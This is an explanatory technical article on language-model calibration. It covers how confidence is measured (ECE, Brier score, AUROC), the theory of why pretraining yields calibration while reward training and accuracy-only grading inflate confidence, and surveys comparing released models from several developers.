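# Calibration of language models: why it differs between model families and whether it survives fine-tuning

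## What calibration means for a language model and how it is measured

A language model answers a question by assigning probabilities to possible next words and picking among them. Its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. One remedy is to attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer. The model is calibrated when these confidences match how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 should be correct. The model is overconfident at that level if only 50% are correct, and underconfident if 90% are.

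Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. They studied image and document classifiers, and found that the large networks of the time were more accurate than their smaller predecessors but also more overconfident. Researchers have since carried the definition over to language models.

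Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gives every answer with confidence 0.7 and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't show which answers to doubt. A model that is right 90% of the time but gives every answer with confidence 0.99 is more accurate but worse calibrated. Developers publish many accuracy figures but hardly any calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Outside researchers therefore have to work out why calibration differs between developers' models and whether good calibration survives further training.

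### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". At least three numbers could be called its confidence (the values below are invented).

*Token confidence* is computed from the probability a model gives each token, a word or piece of a word, based on the text before it. If "Canberra" takes two tokens with probabilities 0.90 and 0.98, the answer has probability 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88. Longer answers get smaller products, so researchers often take the geometric mean over the tokens instead. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the probability of a single letter is enough. In free text, the model's probability for one answer is also spread across different wordings, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra".

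*Sampled confidence* avoids this problem by asking the model the same question repeatedly. If seven of ten sampled answers name Canberra and three name Sydney, the confidence in Canberra is 0.7. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to reduce each response to a short standard answer, then took the share of responses with the most common answer as the confidence.

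*Stated confidence* is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%" or "almost certain". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also count unprompted behaviour, such as hedging or refusing to answer, as a signal that users read and act on.

So one answer can carry 0.88, 0.7 and 0.9 at once, and a model may be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly calibrated on another. The signals also differ in cost and resolution. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared them on text classification. Token confidence cost no more than producing the label alone, while stated confidence cost 1.7 times as much and four samples cost four times as much. Stated confidence was also very coarse. On a set of film-review sentences, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B used only eight different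 values, and more than half of its answers were given exactly 95%. This limits the choice of how many doubtful answers to discard. Discarding the 23.6% with the lowest stated confidence left an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next available threshold discarded 39.7%. Results also depend on the wording around the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) counts the settings in which changing that wording changes whether token or stated confidence does better.

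Users of a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights and sells access through an interface, cannot choose freely among the three. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities and that Google's Gemini models stopped returning them at version 3.1 Pro, while OpenAI's GPT models still returned them at version 5.4. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reported that Gemini 3.6 Flash does not return them either, and the reply was that no Gemini 3 model does any longer. OpenAI has since restricted access too. According to its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, token probabilities are available only with reasoning switched off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow.

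Stated confidence therefore remains visible everywhere, and a user can estimate sampled confidence by sending the same question many times, but some interfaces restrict this sampling. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's interface for programs written for OpenAI's models allows only one answer per request and, on Claude 4.7 and later, rejects requests to make sampling less random than the default.

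### The stages a model passes through

Whichever signal a researcher reads, its calibration may depend on what developers and users have done to the model up to that point.

The developer first pretrains the model to predict each next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests with good responses. Preference training then moves it towards responses that people prefer. In one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs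 themselves, without a reward model. Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer to a problem, for example in mathematics, and the model receives a reward if the answer is right.

Models often undergo two further changes after release. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Downstream fine-tuning is additional training by a user or company for a particular job, such as sorting insurance claims. Either can unintentionally change the model's confidence.

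### The measures

All the common measures use a confidence $c_i$ and an outcome $y_i$ for each answer $i$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

The simplest is the overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy over $N$ answers:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

A positive gap means overconfidence on the whole and a negative one underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, however. Expected calibration error (ECE) limits the cancelling by first sorting the answers into bins of similar confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. It takes the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin and averages these distances, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

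$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. ECE does not show the direction of the error, which is a reason to report the gap beside it.

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

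AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination: how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. With $c^{+}$ for the confidence of the correct answer, $c^{-}$ for that of the wrong one, and ties counting as half a win,

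$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 600 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 480 (80%) are correct, and 400 with confidence 0.6, of which 240 (60%) are correct. The 0.6 answers are exactly calibrated and the 0.9 answers are overconfident by 0.1, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. For the Brier score, the 480 correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the 120 wrong ones 0.81 each, for a total of 102. The 240 correct answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the 160 wrong ones 0.36 each, for a total of 96. The Brier score is therefore (102 + 96) / 1,000 = 0.198.

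If further training raises the two confidences to 0.95 and 0.8 without changing any answers, ECE becomes 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.17, nearly three times as large. The ranking stays the same because the same 600 answers still have higher confidence than the other 400. The table compares these two cases with one in which the confidences are corrected to 0.8 and 0.6 and another in which every answer gets a confidence of 0.72, the model's overall accuracy.

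| Confidence of the 600 / the 400 answers | Gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 / 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.222 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |
| 0.72 / 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |

The inflated confidences in the second row are easy to repair, even though they look like the worst case. Anyone who knows the true hit rates can replace 0.95 with 0.8 and 0.8 with 0.6, which reduces ECE to zero. The last row also has an ECE of zero, but all 1,000 answers have the same confidence, so no rule that replaces one number with another can separate them again. The damage from training that inflates confidence can therefore be repaired, but training that blurs the difference between good and bad answers destroys information.

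ECE alone cannot distinguish these cases. The Brier score does a little better because it is a proper scoring rule, so in expectation it is lowest when each confidence equals the true chance of being right. By this measure, the uniform 0.72 in the table is worse than the corrected confidences, but only by about 0.01. A researcher also needs AUROC to identify what kind of damage has occurred.

Models can be weak at both calibration and ranking. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured three kinds of confidence in Qwen3-32B and averaged the results over four classification datasets. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.235 and an AUROC of 0.66, token confidence had 0.283 and 0.62, and four-sample confidence had 0.296 and 0.57. Remapping the confidence scores could in principle lower all three ECE values, but the ranking would still be mediocre.

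### Reliability diagrams and temperature scaling

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The model in the first row of the table has one point on the diagonal, at 0.6, and one below it, at confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent a few answers or most of them. For this reason, many papers also print a histogram of the confidences.

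The usual repair for token confidence is temperature scaling. Before a model outputs probabilities it computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each option $k$. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant $T$ before converting them:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and lowers the confidence in the top option, while a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. Researchers choose the $T$ that gives the correct answers the highest likelihood on a set of questions held out from training. In the 2017 experiments, adjusting this one constant cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

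Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within each question, so the model gives the same answers with the same accuracy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. It also points out that if the model gets every question used to fit $T$ right, the best-fitting $T$ shrinks towards zero and pushes all confidences towards certainty. This is a real risk with a small set of easy questions.

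Temperature scaling can change how questions rank by confidence, and AUROC depends on that ranking. Suppose one four-option question has probabilities 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and another has 0.65, 0.33, 0.01 and 0.01. At $T = 2$ their top confidences become about 0.47 and 0.51, so the second question now ranks higher. The ranking cannot change if the questions have only two options, or if one instead fits an increasing curve to the confidence number itself. Fitting a curve is also the practical method for stated and sampled confidence, where there may be no logits to divide.

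### Bins and the choice of questions

ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. If 300 of the 400 answers at 0.6 in the worked example were correct, the model would be overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, and ECE with two bins would be 0.12. With all the answers in one bin, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 0.78, so ECE would be zero. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports underestimates of this kind for some models and datasets even with 15 bins, a common choice.

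Too many bins cause the opposite error. Even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy in a bin of five answers will rarely match its confidence exactly, and these chance deviations accumulate instead of cancelling because ECE adds up absolute distances. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins changes with the number of answers, and that bins with equal numbers of answers generally give a less biased estimate than bins of equal width. Small differences in ECE between two papers may therefore come from binning alone.

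The mix of questions affects ECE at least as much. The model in the worked example is right 80% of the time at confidence 0.9 and 60% of the time at 0.6. If those accuracies stay the same on a harder test where only 200 of its 1,000 answers have confidence 0.9, its ECE falls from 0.06 to 0.02. On an easier test with 900 such answers, its ECE rises to 0.09.

AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each, and scored every answer only by the difficulty of its question. This reached an AUROC of 0.83 with an ECE of 0.01. If all the questions had been equally hard, the same method would have done no better than chance. A high AUROC on a test of varied difficulty may therefore mean that a model can tell which questions are hard, even if it cannot tell a good answer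 from a bad one to the same question.

Calibration is therefore a property of a model together with a set of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues define it this way and assess each set separately, including trivia and school mathematics. Pooling sets can hide miscalibration. For example, a model that gives every answer with confidence 0.7, and is right on 90% of geography questions and 50% of medical ones, has an ECE of zero on an even mixture of the two but 0.2 on either subject alone. A hospital that relied on the pooled figure would miss the model's overconfidence on medical questions.

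## Theory: why text prediction produces calibration and reward training need not preserve it

Developers train base models to predict text, not to report how sure they are, but the loss they minimise, cross-entropy, also penalises miscalibration. For each token of training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so confident mistakes raise the loss far more than hesitant ones.

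Suppose a model gives its favourite answer probability 0.7 on a certain group of questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each question have only one other possible answer, with probability 0.3, which is right the other 40% of the time. The average loss per question is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss would be 0.673. The model could therefore lower its loss by moving 0.1 of probability to the other answer on each of these questions, without learning any new facts.

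Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for why training should find such a shift. Applied to this example, it multiplies the favourite's probability by a factor $s$ and rescales so that the two probabilities again sum to 1. The loss becomes

$$L(s) = -0.6\ln(0.7s) - 0.4\ln 0.3 + \ln(0.7s + 0.3),$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which is exactly the overconfidence gap. The slope is zero only when confidence equals accuracy. Otherwise a small change lowers the loss, and training should continue until the gap closes. In their general version, one factor scales every text whose probability exceeds a single threshold, so the result is weaker than a guarantee of low ECE.

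The usual explanation for why cross-entropy favours calibration, that the true probabilities minimise it, does not cover real models, which never reach those probabilities. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that a weaker condition, a form of local loss optimality, is enough. If no smooth remapping of a model's outputs would lower its loss by much, the model is close to calibrated, and the converse also holds. This may also explain the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues found in 2017. Developers of classifiers often keep training for accuracy after the loss on held-out images has started to rise, as Nakkiran and colleagues point out, whereas developers of language models watch the held-out loss and stop before it rises.

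### From tokens to meanings

The argument so far represents each answer as a single option with a single probability. A free-text answer can be worded in different ways, and pretraining never groups those wordings together. Sampled confidence depends on such a grouping, so Nakkiran and colleagues asked why it should be calibrated at all.

They start with a function $B$ that sorts every possible response $z$ to a question $x$ into groups with the same meaning. The probability of group $k$ is the sum over its wordings:

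$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The largest of these sums is the model's confidence $c$ on that question. They then consider adjustments that multiply the probability of every wording in the group with the largest sum by the same factor, $e^{\tau(c)}$, and rescale all the probabilities to total 1. Here $\tau$ can be any function of the confidence with values between −1 and 1. For example, a factor of about 0.643 turns a confidence of 0.7 into 0.6.

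They prove in Theorem 7 that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its cross-entropy loss on that set. The proof uses the same slope as above. Because the loss is convex in the logits, a slope of zero means the model is already at the minimum. A second theorem covers nearly optimal models. For cross-entropy, it implies that the calibration error, measured without bins, is at most the square root of half the loss reduction still available. In the example, the available reduction is about 0.0226, so the error can be at most 0.106. The actual error is 0.1.

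Nakkiran and colleagues assume rather than prove that pretraining makes every such adjustment the model could easily learn. They state this assumption informally and cite a 2024 theorem as partial support. That theorem is about networks that reach the lowest training loss within their class, and actual training may not find those networks.

It remains to say when an adjustment is easy to learn. The model writes one token at a time, so it has to lower the probability of "Canberra" as an answer by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues derived the change needed at each position $i$:

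$$p'(z_i \mid z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\,g_i\bigr]$$

Here $g_i$ is the probability that the response will end up in the largest group once the model has written token $z_i$. Suppose 70% of a model's responses name Canberra, and the model should reduce this share to 60%. If the first token is "Canberra", $g$ is 1 and the token's probability is multiplied by 0.857. If it is "Sydney", $g$ is 0 and the probability is multiplied by 1.33. If it is "The", both answers are still possible. If $g$ is still 0.7 at that point, the probability of "The" does not change, and the model makes the correction later in the sentence.

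The model can therefore make the adjustment if it can predict, at each point, how likely it is to finish with its most probable answer. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that adding a small circuit to the original network is then enough (Theorem 10). They did not prove that training will find this circuit, only that a network can represent it.

The main claim, which relies on both the theorems and the unproved assumption, is that a base model should be calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, before writing anything. The model doesn't need to know which answer is right, so a researcher can check this condition without an answer key.

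### How the predictions fared

Nakkiran and colleagues drew three predictions from this. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Post-training with an objective other than cross-entropy may break the calibration, because the equivalence between calibration and local optimality depends on the loss. Reasoning before answering may also break it, since a model often cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem.

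The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. (The paper's text mentions Gemini, but its model list contains Gemma, Google's open-weight family.) The four datasets were GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), and TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual questions). The researchers asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, on the mathematics sets, written reasoning followed by an answer. They drew 50 responses to each question and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that avoids hard bin edges.

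Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, and answering in a sentence rather than a word made little difference. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and most of these were overconfident. This agrees with the predictions, but a developer's post-trained model differs from its base model in many ways, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of the training objective.

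Three models with a common origin allow a closer comparison. The Zephyr project built two assistants from the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1. One received only instruction tuning, which uses cross-entropy, and the other was then also trained with DPO, which does not. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two models were better calibrated. The theory predicts this result, but the evidence comes from one lineage and one training recipe. In their 2025 preprint, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the damage to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, but in the abstract of the 2026 conference version they refer to instruction-tuning procedures in general. Instruction tuning with cross-entropy does not guarantee calibration if the example responses differ from the questions later used to measure it.

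Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often led the others by only a little. If 30 of the 50 answers agree, for example, sampled confidence is 0.6, although the shared answer may be right nearly every time. The same base models were calibrated when they had to answer at once, so the mathematics itself did not cause the underconfidence. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. Part of the effect of reasoning comes from the definition of calibration, which compares the accuracy of a majority vote with the share of votes. Still, models that always reason before answering do not meet the theory's main condition, whatever their post-training.

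The last test measured that condition directly. Nakkiran and colleagues collected 50 answers to each GSM8K question from each of five Qwen2.5 base models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a LoRA, a small set of added weights, to produce the final answers immediately in the same proportions. For the models that reasoned, the LoRA had to skip the reasoning and predict its outcome. They then compared the LoRA's error in predicting the model's answer distribution with the original model's calibration error.

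Across the 15 combinations of model and answer style, larger misses went with larger calibration errors. Most of the large misses came from the reasoning runs, so the 15 points are little more than a comparison of reasoning and direct answers on one dataset. The most informative exception is the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in full sentences without reasoning. The LoRA predicted its answers poorly, and the model was also poorly calibrated.

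### What a reward does to the probabilities

In preference training by RLHF and in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the developer gives each whole response $y$ a reward $r(y)$ and trains the model to raise the average. The objective often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model $p$. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the new model $p'$ should maximise

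$$\sum_y p'(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p'(y)\ln\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each $p'(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

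Solving for $p'(y)$ gives

$$p'(y) \;\propto\; p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists had also derived it before language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read it as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Calibration would survive an update on evidence about which answer is true, but here the evidence is about which answer earns a reward, so calibration may be lost.

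The formula also has the same form as the adjustments in Theorem 7, with $r/\beta$ in place of $\tau$. If the base model is calibrated, no such adjustment lowers its cross-entropy loss. A reward that consistently favours the model's top answers moves it away from this minimum.

Suppose a calibrated base model gives one answer probability 0.7 and another 0.3, and the first is right on 70% of such questions. Human raters prefer the first answer, so its reward is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Then

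$$p'(\text{first}) = \frac{0.7\,e^{2}}{0.7\,e^{2} + 0.3} = \frac{5.17}{5.47} \approx 0.945.$$

The model's favourite answer is the same as before and is still right on 70% of the questions, but its confidence is now 0.945. The overconfidence gap has grown from zero to 0.245. A weaker penalty, meaning a smaller $\beta$, makes it larger:

| $\beta$ | Confidence in the first answer | Accuracy of that answer | Gap |
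|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.70 | 0.245 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the highest reward counts (*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, 2026), so a lead of 0.001 is enough to push the confidence to 1. Korbak and Perez call this distribution collapse. If several responses share the highest reward, maximising reward alone does not determine how the model should divide its probability among them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that any positive penalty makes this division unique. By the formula above, equally rewarded responses keep their original proportions, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" would keep their ratio while "Sydney" disappeared.

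Confidence can rise in the same way when the reward doesn't depend on raters' taste. Suppose an automatic checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model cannot tell on which of these questions the first answer is wrong. The first answer then earns 0.7 on average and the second 0.3, an advantage of 0.4. With $\beta = 0.5$, training raises confidence from 0.70 to 0.84. If the model picks its answer at random according to its probabilities, it is right 58% of the time before training (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), about 64% at a confidence of 0.84, and 70% at a confidence of 1. A developer would see better results on single answers even though the model had learned nothing new about the questions.

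Whether the inflated confidence can be corrected depends on how the reward varies across questions. The formula adds the reward advantage divided by $\beta$ to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, of the first answer. If the advantage is 1 on every two-answer question and $\beta = 0.5$, all the log-odds rise by 2, and subtracting 2 restores them. Temperature scaling doesn't restore them because it divides the log-odds instead of subtracting a constant. A temperature of 3.36 would bring a confidence of 0.945 back to its original 0.7, but a confidence that was originally 0.9 would end up at 0.78.

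A reward that varies between questions can do more damage by changing which question has the higher confidence. If the question that started at 0.9 has an advantage of only 0.2, its confidence rises to 0.93, which is now lower than that of the question that started at 0.7. No remapping of the confidence number can restore the original order. Without a penalty, both confidences end at 1, so they no longer rank the questions at all.

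A developer can avoid the problem by making the reward depend on calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out conditions under which a reward for answers with stated confidence favours both accuracy and calibration. It discusses an earlier scheme that, in its simplest form, gives a model 1 point if its answer is correct and, either way, subtracts the Brier score of its stated confidence. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a model with chance $q$ of being right maximises its expected reward by stating $q$. That expected reward is $q^2$, which increases with $q$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

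### Grading that favours a guess

Developers also select data, training methods and finished models by benchmark scores. A benchmark's scoring rule can therefore influence a model even if it never serves as a training reward. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks push models towards guessing. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, allowed partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

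Under such a rule, any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention, even if the chance is 1%. A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and an abstention scores zero, a model with chance $q$ of being right gains by answering only when

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $q > t$. A penalty of 3 points thus makes an answer worthwhile only above 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it.

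*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of scoring rules using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered in the ordinary way and then with a simple safeguard, in which the model wrote two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%. A developer using accuracy, the usual measure, would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point per error, the safeguard raised the mean scores of all four models, in Gemini's case from 0.46 to 0.55.

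The same experiment directly indicated overconfidence. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at 3 points means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough to avoid a negative score.

This supports the claim about incentives. It is weaker evidence about causes, because the experiment changed how finished models were graded but did not train any under a different rule. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extend the argument from guessing to calibration in general. They argue that standard training will keep degrading calibration as long as developers do not measure it. They also point to causes other than grading. For instance, instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it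 appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

However, some departures from a base model's probabilities are harmless. Kalai and colleagues proved that a calibrated base model must make errors on facts it had no way to learn. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should give wrong dates for at least about 20% of birthdays. The model has learned that a date belongs there, so it spreads its probability over many dates and produces one of them. An assistant that says "I don't know" no longer matches the text distribution, but it doesn't mislead anyone. Post-training may therefore have to give up calibration to the text distribution to make the assistant more honest.

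### Stated confidence, unfamiliar questions and the size of the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues' result covers sampled confidence, and they leave stated confidence to later work. When a model writes "I'm 90% sure", the 90% is part of the text. Cross-entropy trains a base model to write such phrases where people would, and people are not always calibrated, so a model that matched the training text perfectly could reproduce its writers' overconfidence.

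The guarantee also applies only to questions from the training distribution, and no developer pretrains a model on GSM8K alone. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining text is broad enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on each of their test sets. They expect exceptions, such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the most frequent answer in ordinary text may be false. To be calibrated on several subjects at once, a model must also be able to tell them apart. Otherwise opposite errors can cancel, as in the earlier example of geography and medicine, without raising the loss in a way that training could easily correct. The four test sets that Nakkiran and colleagues used were easy to tell apart, so their experiments hardly tested this condition.

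The theory also does not predict how much calibration a particular model loses in post-training. The formula for $p'$ describes the optimum, which training may not reach, and the result depends on $\beta$ and on how strongly the reward favours each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues say only that they have no reason to expect calibration after training with other objectives, and that their theory does not rule it out. Two developers could use the same method with different penalties and rewards and get gaps as different as the 0.09 and 0.245 in the table above.

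## Surveys of released models: how confidence differs between developers

Calibration surveys test released models from several developers on the same questions. Most ask the models to state their confidence, since several developers now withhold token probabilities. The surveys from 2025 and 2026 found large differences between models, but their rankings conflict. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first in one survey and came fifth of six in another.

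### Three developers on the same 200 questions

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that no developer can train on them. Some questions describe a physical scene, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in it, and others require arithmetic in several steps. The rest ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model chose one of four options and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that it was right. The prompt explained that 25 meant a random guess.

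The 15 models' Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random with a confidence of 0.25. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so two models with the same score can differ in both. A simple check is to compare each model's score with $a(1-a)$, the score it would have received if it had given every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy $a$.

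| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with uniform confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
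| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 improved on its uniform score by 0.079. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by only 0.040 and matched Claude's total mainly by getting more answers right. The volunteer was less accurate than either model but improved by 0.103. Anyone who knew Flash-Lite's overall accuracy would have done better to ignore its stated confidences.

The leading models differ only slightly. Their results varied by about 0.01 between repeated runs, but every run used the same 200 questions, so the repeats do not show how much a different 200 would change the order. On the supposedly unknowable questions, the stronger models usually gave 25% confidence but were right far more often, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues interpret as underconfidence. However, nobody should be able to beat chance on a truly unknowable question, and the volunteer, at 28%,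 hardly did. The answer options may have contained hints that the models picked up.

### Easy questions, hard questions and questions chosen for failure

Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from differences in how hard their questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models from five developers on six question sets, following a preregistered analysis plan. Overall, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. The table gives the overconfidence gap, in percentage points, for one model from each developer on four of the sets.

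| | Reading comprehension (SAT) | True-or-false trivia | Logic puzzles (LSAT) | Judging a supplied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | −22 | −3 | −15 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6 | +14 | +1 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −7 | +11 | +4 | +9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −16 | +8 | +26 | +44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −6 | +12 | +51 | +12 |

All five models were underconfident on the reading questions, which they answered with 92% to 99% accuracy. On the logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 45% of the time and Llama 38%, and only these two were badly overconfident. The other three were right at least 95% of the time. The ranking of developers therefore depends on the type of question. OpenAI's o3, for example, had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy on trivia and the largest on reading.

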